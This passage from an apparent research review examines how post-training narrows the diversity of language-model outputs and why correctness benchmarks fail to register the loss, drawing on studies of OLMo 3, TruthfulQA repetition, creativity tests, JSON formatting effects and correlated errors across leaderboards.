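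These results weaken the case for a general trend toward uniformity, but Parikh didn't repeat Patel and colleagues' test. Parikh compared every model with the whole panel, old and new, while Patel and colleagues compared models only with their contemporaries. Models from 2023 could have agreed closely with one another on answers that are less common now.

Parikh's data also raise a question about the trend that Qiu and colleagues found. Many recent models can reason before they reply, and Qiu and colleagues switched this off to make newer models comparable with older ones. Of 25 such models in Parikh's panel, 22 gave more conventional answers with their default reasoning setting than with reasoning off. The average score was 1.54 bits with the default setting and 2.10 bits with reasoning off. If the same holds for longer replies, newer models may be more alike in everyday use than in Qiu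 and colleagues' study.

### Grammar and vocabulary in news writing

In *More Aligned, Less Diverse?*, Gude, Santos-Ríos and colleagues (2026) compared the form of text from two generations of models on a single task, writing the opening paragraph of a news article. They gave each model the headlines and first three words of *New York Times* articles, then used a formal grammar of English to identify the constructions and types of word in the output. They measured variety with Shannon entropy.

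The newer models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, used a narrower range of constructions than the older ones and a much narrower range of word types. The journalists' writing hardly changed between 2023 and 2025. The older models had used a wider range of word types than the journalists.

This agrees with the greater repetition that Qiu and colleagues found within models, but it can't show that time is the cause. All the older systems were base models, while the newer ones were assistants instructed to write a paragraph of several sentences. Sentences of 15 tokens or fewer made up more than a third of the older models' output and at most 4% of the newer models'. The difference could come from post-training, the prompt or some other change between the generations.

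### Content and form during post-training

Qiu and colleagues studied post-training more directly by comparing OLMo 3 (7 billion parameters) and Tülu 3 (8 billion), two assistants whose developers had published a checkpoint after each stage. They used 263 prompts to measure the distance between the two models at matching stages.

The embedding distance was 0.252 after supervised fine-tuning. It fell to 0.172 after preference optimization and to 0.164 after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, so preference optimization accounts for about nine-tenths of the fall. The two models also grew more alike in content as measured by InfoMatch and BLEU, whereas the content measures moved in different directions across the releases of 2024 to 2026.

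Features of form changed in different ways. The models' distinctive habits, such as stock phrases and headings, became pronounced during supervised fine-tuning. By the end of training, the models differed more in their use of headings and of stock openings and closings, but less in how many list items they wrote. The gap in how varied their vocabulary was widened during preference optimization and then narrowed. Post-training can therefore make two models' content more similar while leaving their styles more distinct.

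The comparison covers only one pair of models, and the distance between them may have fallen partly because each model repeated itself more. The Allen Institute for AI developed both assistants, so similar training data or methods may have made them more alike in a way that wouldn't happen with models from competing companies.

The comparison also provides little evidence about what happened before supervised fine-tuning. The researchers had to show the base models three worked examples first, and the formatting of those examples can carry over into the replies, so the researchers use the base models only as a rough reference.

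## Diversity before and after post-training

To show that a language model has lost diversity, researchers have to compare it with an earlier version of itself, and the obvious choice is the base model. Comparing it with people isn't enough, because a model whose answers are less varied than people's may never have been as varied. Base models don't answer requests directly, though, so researchers have to find a prompt that elicits answers, and the choice of prompt affects how varied those answers are.

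### Three routes from one base model

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, followed OLMo 3 from its base model through each stage of post-training. They compared 13 checkpoints that share a base model with 7 billion parameters:

- The Think line learns to write out its reasoning before it answers. Two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, wrote its 2.3 million fine-tuning examples.
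- The Instruct line answers directly. Its fine-tuning started from the fine-tuned Think checkpoint and used 2.2 million examples from more sources, including several GPT models.
- Six RL-Zero models skip supervised fine-tuning and preference optimization and go straight to reinforcement learning.

The 15 tasks ranged from arithmetic to story writing, and each checkpoint answered every prompt 16 times. The researchers measured diversity as the average embedding distance between answers to the same prompt. The table gives the share of the base model's diversity that remained after each stage, averaged over the tasks.

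| Line | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference optimization | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think | 38% | 34% | 38% |
| Instruct | 62% | 39% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | skipped | skipped | 93% |

Both assistants ended with little more than a third of the base model's diversity, but they lost it at different stages. Fine-tuning removed so much from Think that preference optimization had little left to remove, while Instruct lost a good deal at both stages. Since both went through the same sequence of methods, the methods alone can't explain at which stage diversity falls.

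Karouzos and colleagues point to the training data. Two teachers wrote all of Think's examples, which therefore probably covered a narrow range, while Instruct's came from more sources. A second round of fine-tuning, on this broader data, made the model more varied again, raising the figure from Think's 38% to Instruct's 62%. Some of that variety came with worse answers, though. When a judge model compared summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles with reference summaries, the fine-tuned Think checkpoint won 97% of the comparisons and the fine-tuned Instruct checkpoint won 20%. The two datasets also differ in more than the number of teachers, since Instruct's leaves out the written reasoning and adds examples of calling software functions. Confirming the explanation would require varying only the teachers.

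Writing out the reasoning might narrow the answers, so the researchers also made the Think models skip it. They report that diversity did not recover on any task, and conclude that the narrowing lies in the model's parameters. But their figures show exceptions on the three summarization tasks, where the final Think model's diversity roughly doubled without reasoning, though the summaries got worse. On one of these tasks, diversity rose from 0.16 to 0.32, close to the base model's 0.35. On the other twelve tasks, diversity changed little or fell.

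Task scores mostly rose while diversity fell. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, first-attempt accuracy rose from 56% for the base model to 93% for Think and 80% for Instruct. A judge model chose Think's and Instruct's stories over the base model's about 97% of the time, although the average distance between stories had fallen from 0.54 to 0.20. The RL-Zero models' stories were almost as varied as the base model's, but they won only about half of the comparisons, and the models solved 50% to 61% of the maths problems.

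### Variety among good answers

These scores raise the objection that post-training may have removed mainly bad answers, in which case users lost little of value. Base models ramble and make mistakes, and there are many more ways to be wrong or incoherent than to be right.

Karouzos and colleagues tested this on six tasks with checkable answers by measuring the distance among correct answers only. For the final Instruct model, the last column below shows the fall in distance among correct answers divided by the fall among all answers.

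| Task | All answers, base to Instruct | Correct answers only | Share of the fall that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (requests with checkable rules) | 0.349 to 0.154 | 0.333 to 0.155 | 91% |
| GSM8K (maths) | 0.172 to 0.078 | 0.135 to 0.074 | 65% |
| MBPP (short programs) | 0.291 to 0.069 | 0.196 to 0.058 | 62% |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 0.411 to 0.093 | 0.123 to 0.091 | 10% |

The paper gives lower shares for some tasks, such as 83% for IFEval and 38% for MBPP, but the order is the same. The objection explains nearly all of the loss on HumanEval and very little on IFEval. IFEval is the closest of these tasks to an open-ended request, because many different texts can follow the same rules. Both results are somewhat uncertain, though. A rambling text can still pass IFEval's checks, so its "correct" answers aren't necessarily good. On HumanEval, the base model found a working program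 for only 14% of the 164 problems in 16 attempts, so its figure is based on at most 23 problems.

Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, build quality into the measure itself. They argue that diversity alone has limited practical value, since random tokens would be as diverse as possible and useless. Their "effective semantic diversity" counts the distinct answers that meet a quality standard and divides by the number of attempts $K$:

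$$\text{effective diversity}=\frac{\text{number of distinct valid answers}}{K}$$

They applied the idea to 108 programming prompts that describe only the input, such as a list of tuples of four numbers, and let the model write any program that processes it. A program is valid if it runs on every test input without an error and returns something. Two valid programs count as the same if they return the same results on all the test inputs, even if their code differs, so no judge model is involved.

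Suppose a base model writes ten programs. Only three run, and each does something different, so its effective diversity is 0.3. If an assistant writes ten programs and nine run, but those nine do only five different things, its effective diversity is 0.5. The assistant's working programs are less varied (five distinct in nine, against three in three), but it gives the user more distinct programs that work.

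Shypula and colleagues compared base, fine-tuned and preference-tuned models built on Llama 2 and Llama 3.1. The preference-tuned models often scored as less diverse on measures that ignore quality. Their valid programs were less varied, but they wrote so many more valid programs that their effective diversity was higher.

The paper also defines a pairwise version of the measure for programs. This version counts a working program and a broken one as fully different, so a model that wrote the same program repeatedly but broke it half the time would get credit for diversity.

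Stories have no test inputs, so there a judge model, GPT-4.1 mini, scored each story's quality $V$ and each pair's similarity, both from 0 to 1:

$$d(a,b)=V(a)\,V(b)\,\bigl(1-\text{Sim}(a,b)\bigr)$$

Preference-tuned models had higher effective diversity here too. But the formula multiplies the two stories' quality scores, so quality can outweigh similarity. Two stories with a quality of 0.9 and a similarity of 0.7 get a distance of 0.24, while two with a quality of 0.4 and a similarity of 0.3 get 0.11. The result therefore depends heavily on the judge, which may give higher scores to the polished style of other assistants.

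Effective diversity is a useful measure for someone who generates many candidates and throws away the bad ones. It is less useful for judging how similar the answers are when many people each ask once. Suppose 100 people ask an assistant for a metaphor about time. If 85 get a river and the other 15 each get a different good metaphor, the assistant has produced 16 distinct good answers. A base model that gave 10 different good metaphors and 90 unusable ones would score lower, even though 85 of the assistant's 100 users received the same idea.

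### Preferences the base model already has

Fortier, Chen and West (2026) argue in *Is Convergence Inevitable?* that post-training mostly reveals preferences the model acquired in pretraining, the next-token training that produces the base model. They first measured within-model similarity after each stage, using the 100 Infinity-Chat test prompts with the original sampling settings and embedding model.

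| Model | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference optimization | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3, 7 billion parameters | 0.790 | 0.822 | 0.831 |
| OLMo 3, 32 billion | 0.812 | 0.837 | 0.837 |
| Tülu 3.1, 8 billion | 0.706 | 0.802 | 0.807 |
| Tülu 3, 70 billion | 0.732 | 0.819 | 0.815 |

They conclude that convergence is already established after supervised fine-tuning. The prompts with the most uniform replies at that point were largely the same ones that had the most uniform replies later.

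The conclusion fits the OLMo 3 figures, since the later stages added no more than about 0.04 to the similarity. It fits Tülu less well, because preference optimization removed about a third of the distance that remained between its replies. After fine-tuning, the smaller Tülu model's replies had a similarity of 0.706, which is about what Schaeffer and colleagues found for pairs of replies that answer the same prompt with different ideas, so by this measure the model had hardly converged at that stage. The comparison leaves out the base models, so it can't show how much of the similarity arose during fine-tuning.

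A second experiment addresses the cause more directly. Fortier and colleagues fine-tuned the base version of Llama 3.1 8B on 950 general examples plus 30 metaphors that taught it the form "[topic] is a [something]". None of the 30 was about the five topics they then tested: time, nostalgia, doubt, language and hope. The model still often gave the same comparisons, such as a river for time and a photograph for nostalgia. On average, the most common comparison for a topic made up 39% of the replies.

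The researchers then added one metaphor per topic to the training examples. The metaphor's share of replies rose to between 48% and 92% when it was already the model's most common one for that topic, but reached only 1% to 12% when it was the sixth most common. Metaphors about food, such as time as a sandwich, had no effect.

They conclude from this that fine-tuning can amplify convergence but can't introduce it. Their follow-up weakens the second claim, because five to seven copies of the sandwich metaphor were enough for the model to adopt it. Developers fine-tune on far larger datasets, which could easily contain a cliché more than seven times. The fine-tuned Instruct checkpoint of OLMo 3 also gives a wider range of answers, which is another sign that fine-tuning data can change how varied a model's answers are.

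The training objective can also affect diversity. In *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Klypa and Cherednichenko (2026) report that output narrowed after fine-tuning across several models. They attribute this to the model neglecting rare patterns in the fine-tuning data and forgetting some of what it learned in pretraining. To counter it, they change the loss, the quantity that training minimizes. One part of the change multiplies the loss for each token by $(1-p)^\gamma$, where $p$ is the probability the model already gives that token. With $\gamma$ at 2, a token with probability 0.9 keeps only 1% of its usual loss and a token with probability 0.1 keeps 81%, so training concentrates on what the model hasn't yet learned. Another part keeps the model from becoming overconfident. They report more diverse output at a similar quality, which suggests that at least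 part of the narrowing is avoidable.

### How the prompt changes the reference

Prompting alone can make a base model look varied or repetitive. Fortier and colleagues gave three base models the opening "Here is a metaphor about time: time is" and got a wide range of continuations, some of them rambling. Llama's metaphors for nostalgia ranged from "the smell of vanilla when you enter the kitchen of a grandmother" to "a form of schizophrenia". When they put "Sure! Happy to help." before the opening, as an assistant might, the answers narrowed sharply, and 87% of Llama's metaphors about time used a river.

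The example metaphors in the prompt also affected diversity. When the examples were well known, 82% of the metaphors about time compared it to a river. When the examples were less conventional, 27% did, and 71% were spread over 26 other comparisons.

A base model therefore has no single level of diversity, so a figure such as the 62% that Think lost during fine-tuning depends on how the researchers prompted the base model. Part of what post-training removes may be this sensitivity to wording. Base models also don't reflect only human writing. Qwen3's base model needed less prompting to converge, perhaps because its pretraining data contained more assistant-like text.

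### From one model's habits to agreement between families

A model can give repetitive answers that still differ from other models' answers. With the "Happy to help" opening, Llama's base model mostly compared time to a river, while OLMo 3's mostly compared it to a thief. A loss of diversity within models makes families similar only if they converge on the same answers, and neither the OLMo 3 lineage comparison nor effective diversity measures whether they do. However, the study with 25 measures found that OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 became more similar during post-training, mainly at preference optimization.

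The three base models give some evidence that agreement can start earlier. These were their most common comparisons with that opening:

| Topic | Llama 3.1 | OLMo 3 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | River (87%) | Thief (85%) | Thief (76%) |
| Doubt | Shadow (51%) | Shadow (30%) | Shadow (37%) |
| Language | Bridge (21%) | Bridge (56%) | Bridge (43%) |
| Hope | Light (33%) | Candle (29%) | Lighthouse (34%) |
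| Nostalgia | Time machine (30%) | Blanket (31%) | Ghost (16%) |

All three agree on doubt and language, and they come close on hope. The river, the best-known case of agreement between assistants, fits this pattern less well. OLMo 3's base model used the thief more often, yet all six metaphors about time that the paper prints from its post-trained checkpoints use a river. Six replies are not many, but they suggest that post-training moved OLMo 3 towards the answer other families give in this case.

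Samanta, Holtzman and West (2026) provide the most direct evidence on why separate families might agree. In *Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics*, they compared one family's base model with another family's assistant on 15 random-number tasks, such as choosing a digit or rolling a die. The families were OLMo 2 and Tülu 3, which is built on Llama 3.1. For each task, they started the model's reply with one of 100 openings, from "According to my calculations, the number is" to "Beep boop! Computing... The answer is", and collected 2,000 valid answers per opening.

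In the base models, the opening mattered a great deal. One made 7 the favourite digit and another made it 1. After supervised fine-tuning, every opening led to nearly the same distribution, and that distribution closely matched one that the base model already produced with some opening. The researchers call the match a seed and define it as the base distribution with the smallest average squared difference from the fine-tuned ones:

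$$x_{\text{seed}}=\arg\min_{x_b\in X_{\text{base}}}\frac{1}{|X_{\text{SFT}}|}\sum_{x_i\in X_{\text{SFT}}}\text{MSE}(x_b,x_i)$$

$X_{\text{base}}$ and $X_{\text{SFT}}$ are the sets of distributions from the base and fine-tuned models, with one distribution per opening in each set. Later stages mostly concentrated probability on numbers that the seed already made more likely.

They then looked for the seed in a base model from a different family. For example, they searched OLMo 2's base model for the opening whose answers best matched those of the fine-tuned Tülu 3. Tülu 3's answers still moved towards that seed's answers during fine-tuning, and in the later stages they became more concentrated on the numbers that seed produced most often. If base models from different developers learn similar habits from similar text, and fine-tuning selects among those habits, assistants could give similar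 answers without any developer copying another's model.

Samanta and colleagues chose the borrowed seed for its fit to the other family's fine-tuned answers, yet they describe it as predicting that family's behaviour. The best of 100 varied distributions might match fairly well by luck, especially for a task with only six or ten possible answers. A real prediction would require choosing the seed before looking at the other model. The two training pipelines are also less independent than the paper claims, since both assistants come from the Allen Institute for AI.

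Random numbers are also very different from slogans and advice. When the researchers tried random colour names and one-word metaphors about time, they couldn't recover a seed in the base model with their 100 openings, so the borrowed-seed test hasn't been tried on open-ended prompts.

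## Why a correctness score does not register lost diversity

Post-training can raise a model's benchmark scores while narrowing the range of its answers, as it did with OLMo 3. The scores don't reflect the narrowing because they average the grades of single answers, and diversity depends on how answers compare with one another. Harder questions or a more careful grader wouldn't fix this, since each answer would still be graded on its own.

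### The score as an average of single grades

Let $\pi(y\mid x)$ be the probability that a model gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and let $q(x,y)$ be the grade for that answer, from 0 to 1. Over $N$ prompts, the model's expected score is

$$S(\pi)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{x}\sum_{y}\pi(y\mid x)\,q(x,y)$$

This formula is linear in the probabilities, so if a model moves a tenth of its probability from one answer to another, its score on that prompt changes by a tenth of the difference between their grades. If both answers get full marks, the score doesn't change. For a set of equally good answers, the score depends only on their total probability, not on how the model divides it among them.

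Measures of diversity multiply probabilities together, because they compare pairs of answers. The probability that two independent answers to the same prompt match is

$$M(\pi)=\sum_{y}\pi(y\mid x)^2$$

and the probability that answers from two different models match is

$$M(\pi_1,\pi_2)=\sum_{y}\pi_1(y\mid x)\,\pi_2(y\mid x)$$

Average cosine similarity works the same way, except that each pair of answers contributes a cosine instead of a match or a mismatch.

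A score that averages grades given to each answer separately can't reward variety, whatever the grades measure. Suppose one model always compares time to a river, another always compares it to a thief, and a third uses each comparison half the time. The third model is the most varied, but its score is the average of the other two, so it can't be higher than both. This is true even if the grade rates how original each answer is.

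The argument doesn't apply to scores that depend on several answers, such as pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds.

### Four acceptable answers and two families

Suppose a prompt has four acceptable answers, which compare time to a river, a thief, a weaver or a sculptor, and each gets a grade of 1. One model gives each answer 25% of the time, and another always answers with the river. Both models average 1.00, but two answers from the first match $4\times 0.25^2=25\%$ of the time, while two from the second always match.

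The same thing happens with two model families. In each row of this table, both models score 1.00:

| Family A | Family B | Two answers from A match | Two answers from B match | An answer from A matches one from B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four equally | All four equally | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Always river | All four equally | 100% | 25% | 25% |
| Always river | Always river | 100% | 100% | 100% |
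| Always river | Always thief | 100% | 100% | 0% |

When family A starts giving only the river answer, the probability that the two families agree stays at 25%. It then rises to 100% if family B also gives only the river answer, or falls to 0% if B gives only the thief answer. The correctness scores are the same in all these cases, so they can't be used to tell a market with varied answers from one with a single answer.

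### When one answer scores slightly higher

In practice, graders rarely give four answers exactly the same score. Suppose the river gets 0.92 and the other three get 0.90. The varied model then averages 0.905, and the model that always answers with the river averages 0.92. Every use of another answer lowers the average, so a model that has lost all its variety gets the highest possible score.

A developer who picks the version with the best score would therefore pick the collapsed one, even though each river scores only slightly higher than each thief. Reinforcement learning that maximizes an average reward has the same optimum. Developers often add a penalty for moving too far from the starting model, which can preserve some variety.

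If the model collapsed onto the thief instead, its score would fall from 0.905 to 0.90. On a test with 1,000 pass-or-fail questions, chance typically moves a score near 0.9 by about 0.01, so a drop of 0.005 would go unnoticed. Even a noticeable drop would look like a small loss of quality and wouldn't reveal that the model was repeating itself.

### Four separate obstacles

Correctness scores miss a loss of diversity partly because they average individual grades. There are also several ways a benchmark's design can prevent researchers from recovering diversity from its data.

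If a question has one right answer, a model that always gives it has lost nothing of value. Mathematical solutions can vary in their steps and wording, but not by much. Karouzos and colleagues estimated from embeddings that the base model's correct solutions to GSM8K maths problems amounted to only 1.7 distinct ones per problem, so there was little variety to lose even before post-training.

Collecting only one answer per question leaves no pairs to compare. Two answers per question would be enough to estimate the average match rate across a large benchmark, though not for any single question. People who build software with language models also run into the problem of relying on single outputs. In interviews for *Beyond One Output* (2026), one of them described recruiting her husband and a graduate student to run prompts by hand hundreds of times to find rare behaviour. Another complained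 that a single output from one model could have come from a different model.

Scoring models one at a time does not measure how similar different models' answers are, even with repeated answers from each model. That requires comparing the models' answers to the same prompts.

A multiple-choice test that records only a letter cannot capture differences in explanations or examples. A required format can also change which answer a model chooses when several are acceptable.

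Removing one of these obstacles leaves the others in place. A benchmark could replace its closed questions with requests for stories and still collect only one story per prompt. Collecting 50 answers to a multiple-choice question would mainly measure how often the model picks the right letter.

### Ten answers to each TruthfulQA question

TruthfulQA is a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions, such as what happens if you eat watermelon seeds. In *The Alignment Tax*, Liu (2026) had two versions of Qwen3-14B, the base model and the post-trained instruct model, each answer the first 200 questions ten times, at temperature 1.0 and with a limit of 40 tokens per answer.

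Software then grouped the answers by spelling, putting two answers in the same group if at least 40% of the two-character strings found in either answer appeared in both.

| Qwen3-14B | Questions where all ten answers fell into one group | Average number of groups |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 1.0% | 9.26 |
| Instruct | 28.5% | 3.58 |

The difference is large, but grouping answers by spelling is crude. It can merge answers that use similar words to say opposite things, and the base model's 9.26 groups could include many rewordings of the same answer. When Liu grouped the instruct model's answers by having a language model check whether they implied each other, only 6% to 9% of the questions had a single group. With embeddings, about 71% did. Liu grouped the base model's answers only by spelling, so the gap in meaning between the two versions could be much smaller or larger.

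The instruct model's rate also depends on the length limit. On 50 questions, raising the limit from 40 to 200 tokens lowered the instruct model's rate from 32% to 8%, while the base model's rate stayed near zero. Part of this drop occurs because longer texts have more room to differ in spelling.

Other families showed a much weaker effect. The rate was 5.5% for an instruct version of Llama 3.2 3B and 1.0% for an instruct version of Mistral 7B, which matches the rate for Qwen's base model. The paper compares both models with Qwen's base model rather than their own base models, so these figures don't measure how post-training changed them.

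The paper's checks of the 40% threshold are also inconsistent. A stricter threshold can only split groups, so it should make single groups rarer. The appendix shows this decrease, but in the main text the rate of single groups rises from 28% to 55% as the threshold goes from 30% to 50%. The exact percentages therefore deserve some caution.

The experiment also can't show that diversity fell while the score stayed constant, because Liu doesn't report the base model's accuracy. Still, it shows that a standard benchmark can provide evidence about repetition if the model answers each question several times.

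On questions like these, some repetition is welcome. All ten answers about watermelon seeds correctly said that the seeds pass harmlessly through the body. But repetition can also make mistakes harder to detect, which accuracy doesn't measure. Some detection methods ask a model the same question several times and treat disagreement as a warning. They give no warning when all the answers agree, even if the answers are wrong. When Liu ran an instruct model on 790 of these questions, all ten answers agreed on 40% of them by the spelling method.

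### Fewer words and similar scores on a creativity test

A creativity test gives a clearer example of a score that doesn't fall when variety does. The Divergent Association Task, which asks for ten unrelated nouns, doesn't mark answers right or wrong, but it also grades each list separately, so the linear argument still applies.

Schapiro, Gladstone and colleagues (2026), in *Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?*, compared five base models with their instruct versions. Each model wrote 40 lists, 400 words in total.

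| Model | Average score, base | Average score, instruct | Distinct words, base | Distinct words, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 82.0 | 84.0 | 341 | 13 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.0 | 87.6 | 331 | 236 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 79.4 | 76.1 | 298 | 120 |
| Mistral 7B | 77.2 | 81.2 | 351 | 15 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 65.5 | 77.9 | 159 | 99 |
| Average | 77.4 | 81.4 | 296 | 97 |

The average score rose by 4 points, which could be chance with only five models, while the number of distinct words fell by two-thirds. The instruct version of Mistral 7B drew all 40 lists from only 15 words and put "apple" in every one, yet by score alone it would seem slightly more creative than before.

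The comparison isn't perfectly even. The researchers gave the base models the task as text to complete, and some of the extra words from those models may come from lists that didn't follow the task.

Larger models also repeat themselves on this test. GPT-5.4 had the highest score of 55 instruct models, and 39 of its 40 lists at temperature 1.0 included "quasar". At temperature 2.0, all 40 lists included the word.

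Schapiro and colleagues also wrote a simple program that starts with a random noun and keeps adding the word least similar to those already on the list. Its lists averaged 94.1, compared with 81.1 for the models and 78.4 for people, whose lists were scored by a slightly different method. Repeating one of the program's lists would beat the average person's score.

### MMLU-Pro scores and diversity across models

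Although correctness scores don't respond to diversity, Schapiro and colleagues found that the two were negatively correlated across models. Models with higher scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning, tended to give less diverse answers to the Infinity-Chat test prompts, with a correlation of −0.59. The correlation between MMLU-Pro and NoveltyBench, a test that rewards answers for being both distinct and useful, was weaker, at −0.32.

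The correlation of −0.59 is based on 21 models, which gives a 95% interval of roughly −0.81 to −0.21. It also depends heavily on the weakest models. The rounded scores in the paper give a correlation of about −0.56, which weakens to about −0.35 without Llama 3.2 3B and Mistral 7B.

The diversity figures are also estimates. Jiang and colleagues had published the share of similarities that fell in each tenth of the scale, such as 0.8 to 0.9, so Schapiro and colleagues treated every value as the midpoint of its range. They put the largest possible error at 0.05, which is large when the figures for the 21 models range only from 0.11 to 0.20. Similar errors for every model would still leave the ranking intact.

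A correlation across models also can't show that a benchmark would detect a loss of diversity in any one of them. Models with similar MMLU-Pro scores can differ greatly in diversity, measured here as 1 minus the average similarity of a model's own answers:

| Model | MMLU-Pro accuracy | Diversity on Infinity-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 42% | 0.13 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44% | 0.19 |
| GPT-4o mini | 63% | 0.11 |
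| Llama 3.1 70B | 63% | 0.18 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66% | 0.13 |

From Llama 3.1 70B to Llama 3.3 70B, MMLU-Pro accuracy rose by three points while diversity fell by more than a quarter, so anyone who followed only MMLU-Pro would have seen a small improvement. Across all 21 models, the correlation between MMLU-Pro accuracy and diversity is −0.59, which means that MMLU-Pro accounts for about a third of the variation in diversity.

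The cause of the correlation is unclear. Models with higher scores tend to be larger and newer, and their developers may have put them through more post-training. Any of these could make answers more repetitive, even if the model's knowledge has no effect. The data also cover only repetition within each model, so they can't show whether high-scoring models give similar answers to one another.

*UnpredictaBench* (2026) also found no gain in diversity with size when models shuffled about 40 items. Over 1,000 runs, a Llama 3.2 model with 1 billion parameters produced an average of 37.0 different items, while Qwen3.5 models with 397 billion and 35 billion parameters produced 31.4 and 28.5. Diversity didn't consistently fall with size either, since the larger Qwen model produced more different items than the smaller one. A shuffle should include every item, so the count probably reflects mistakes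 as well as a lack of variety.

Schapiro and colleagues also found no significant correlation between any of the creativity tests they tried and the variety of models' answers to open-ended prompts. For the Divergent Association Task, the correlation with Infinity-Chat diversity was 0.30, and it disappeared once they controlled for MMLU-Pro scores. With only 25 models, though, a correlation had to be about 0.4 or more to be significant, so a moderate relationship could still exist.

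### One-word answers in JSON

Software often asks language models for answers in JSON, a format with labelled fields that other programs can read. Parikh (2026), in *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models*, tested whether the format changes which answer a model picks. The 44 models answered 31 prompts that call for a one-word answer, such as "Name a tree", four times each in plain chat and in five other formats. A grader that accepted any tree would give both oak and ginkgo full marks in every format.

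Parikh used the same measure as in his earlier census, scoring answers by how surprising they were given the other models' answers, here to the same prompt in the same format. Average surprise fell from 1.80 bits in plain chat to 1.58 in JSON, roughly the difference between an answer found in 29% of the other models' replies and one found in 33%.

The effect was larger for the least restrictive prompt, "Pick a word". The share of answers that were "serendipity" rose from 41% in plain chat to 64% in JSON, and the number of distinct answers fell from 52 to 36.

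| Requested format | Change in average surprise, among models that followed the format | Share of "serendipity" for "Pick a word" |
|---|---|---|
| Plain chat | none (reference) | 41% |
| JSON | −0.22 bits | 64% |
| XML | −0.23 bits | 59% |
| YAML | −0.09 bits (not significant) | 65% |
| CSV | −0.09 bits (not significant) | 52% |
| Square brackets | +0.13 bits | 41% |

JSON and XML reliably made answers more conventional across the 31 prompts, but YAML and CSV, which are also formats for structured data, did not. Square brackets made answers less conventional. Structure alone therefore can't explain the effect. Parikh suspects that it comes mainly from training models to use software tools, which often involves JSON, but he can't separate this from the effect of patterns in the original training text.

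The change also varied widely between models. Only six of the 44 changed significantly when considered individually, all towards more common answers. DeepSeek-V3.2 changed most, falling from 2.63 bits to 1.32. For some models, the most frequent answer changed. Claude Fable 5 named cerulean as a colour in none of 20 attempts in plain chat and in all 20 in JSON.

Individual models repeated themselves only slightly more in JSON, with the ratio of distinct answers to samples falling from 0.42 to 0.39. Most of the overall change came from models moving towards answers that other models also gave, so a test that examined each model separately would have missed much of it, even with repeated samples.

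The result came more from asking for JSON than from forcing the model to produce it. Parikh also had the provider's software enforce the format for the 36 models that supported this, which lowered the average by only another 0.03 bits.

These are one-word answers, so the effect on longer ones could differ. Parikh also used only one wording for each format and reached all the models through a single service, where some providers may have ignored the requested temperature. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that diversity measured in one format holds in another. A model's answers in chat may be more varied than those it returns to a program.

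### What two current benchmark suites report

Stanford CRFM's *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)* is an open-source framework for running many benchmarks on many models. Its example datasets include MMLU-Pro, GPQA, IFEval and WildBench. Its documentation lists efficiency, bias and toxicity, but not diversity, as examples of what it measures beyond accuracy. IFEval's prompts allow many different answers, but its usual score is how often a model follows the instructions.

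Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes a widely cited index that combines several benchmarks into one number, with equal weight for four categories: Knowledge Work, Coding, Science and General. According to Raschka, version 5.0 contains nine evaluations. Version 4.3, from September 2026, used different categories (Agents, Coding, General and Scientific Reasoning). Neither version has a category for diversity, although the category names can't rule out a diversity measure inside one of the evaluations.

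Some of the tests that Artificial Analysis reports have detailed grading criteria, but each grade still depends on a single answer. In GDP.pdf, for example, models answer questions about 100 documents, and experts have written 1,275 criteria for the answers. The headline score gives credit for a task only if the answer meets every criterion. GPT-6 Astra led with 33.2% in the results that Artificial Analysis (2026) published in September.

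The index also specifies how many times to repeat each evaluation. Averaging repeated runs makes a score more precise but doesn't measure variety, which would require comparing the repeated answers with one another.

HELM and the Artificial Analysis index are only two suites, and what they measure does not show what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google report in the system cards they publish with new models. A developer could report diversity in a system card even if public leaderboards leave it out.

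## What existing benchmark data and judge ratings can still show

HELM has no diversity score, but both it and Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard publish each model's answer to every question. Researchers can use these records to check, for example, whether two models that fail a question pick the same wrong answer, which a headline score doesn't show. Repeated attempts at a problem and ratings of answer quality also provide limited information about variety.

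### Choosing the same wrong option

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) counted how often two models chose the same option on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. They looked only at these questions because two models that are both right will agree, and that agreement needs no other explanation.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong option, average pair | Expected from random choice |
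|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42.3% | 12.7% |
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33.3% |

Random choice would produce less agreement on Hugging Face than on HELM because most Hugging Face questions have ten options, while HELM's have four. Every pair of models on Hugging Face and 97.5% of pairs on HELM agreed more often than random choice would predict.

Some of the agreement comes from shared origins. On Hugging Face, sharing a company added 6.6 percentage points to agreement, and sharing a base architecture added 7.6. Item-level data can also reveal unexpected similarities. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 chose the same option on 99.87% of the HELM questions that both got wrong. This is hard to explain without some common source, but Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement linking the two.

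Accuracy mattered more than company on HELM. According to the researchers' regression, two models of average accuracy from different companies share about 60% of their errors. If both are one standard deviation more accurate than average, the figure is

$$0.602+0.055+0.054+0.026\approx 0.74$$

whereas a shared company adds only 0.02.

Faulty answer keys could produce part of this trend. Suppose a test has 1,000 four-option questions and the key is wrong on 20 of them. Two strong models both give the truly correct answer to those 20, which are scored as 20 shared errors. If they also both fail 30 other questions and choose the same wrong option on a third of those by chance, they agree on 30 of 50 joint errors, or 60%. Two weak models that both fail 400 other questions, with the same rate of chance agreement, would agree on only about 36% of their joint errors, even if they also matched on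 all 20 faulty questions.

### Agreement beyond chance

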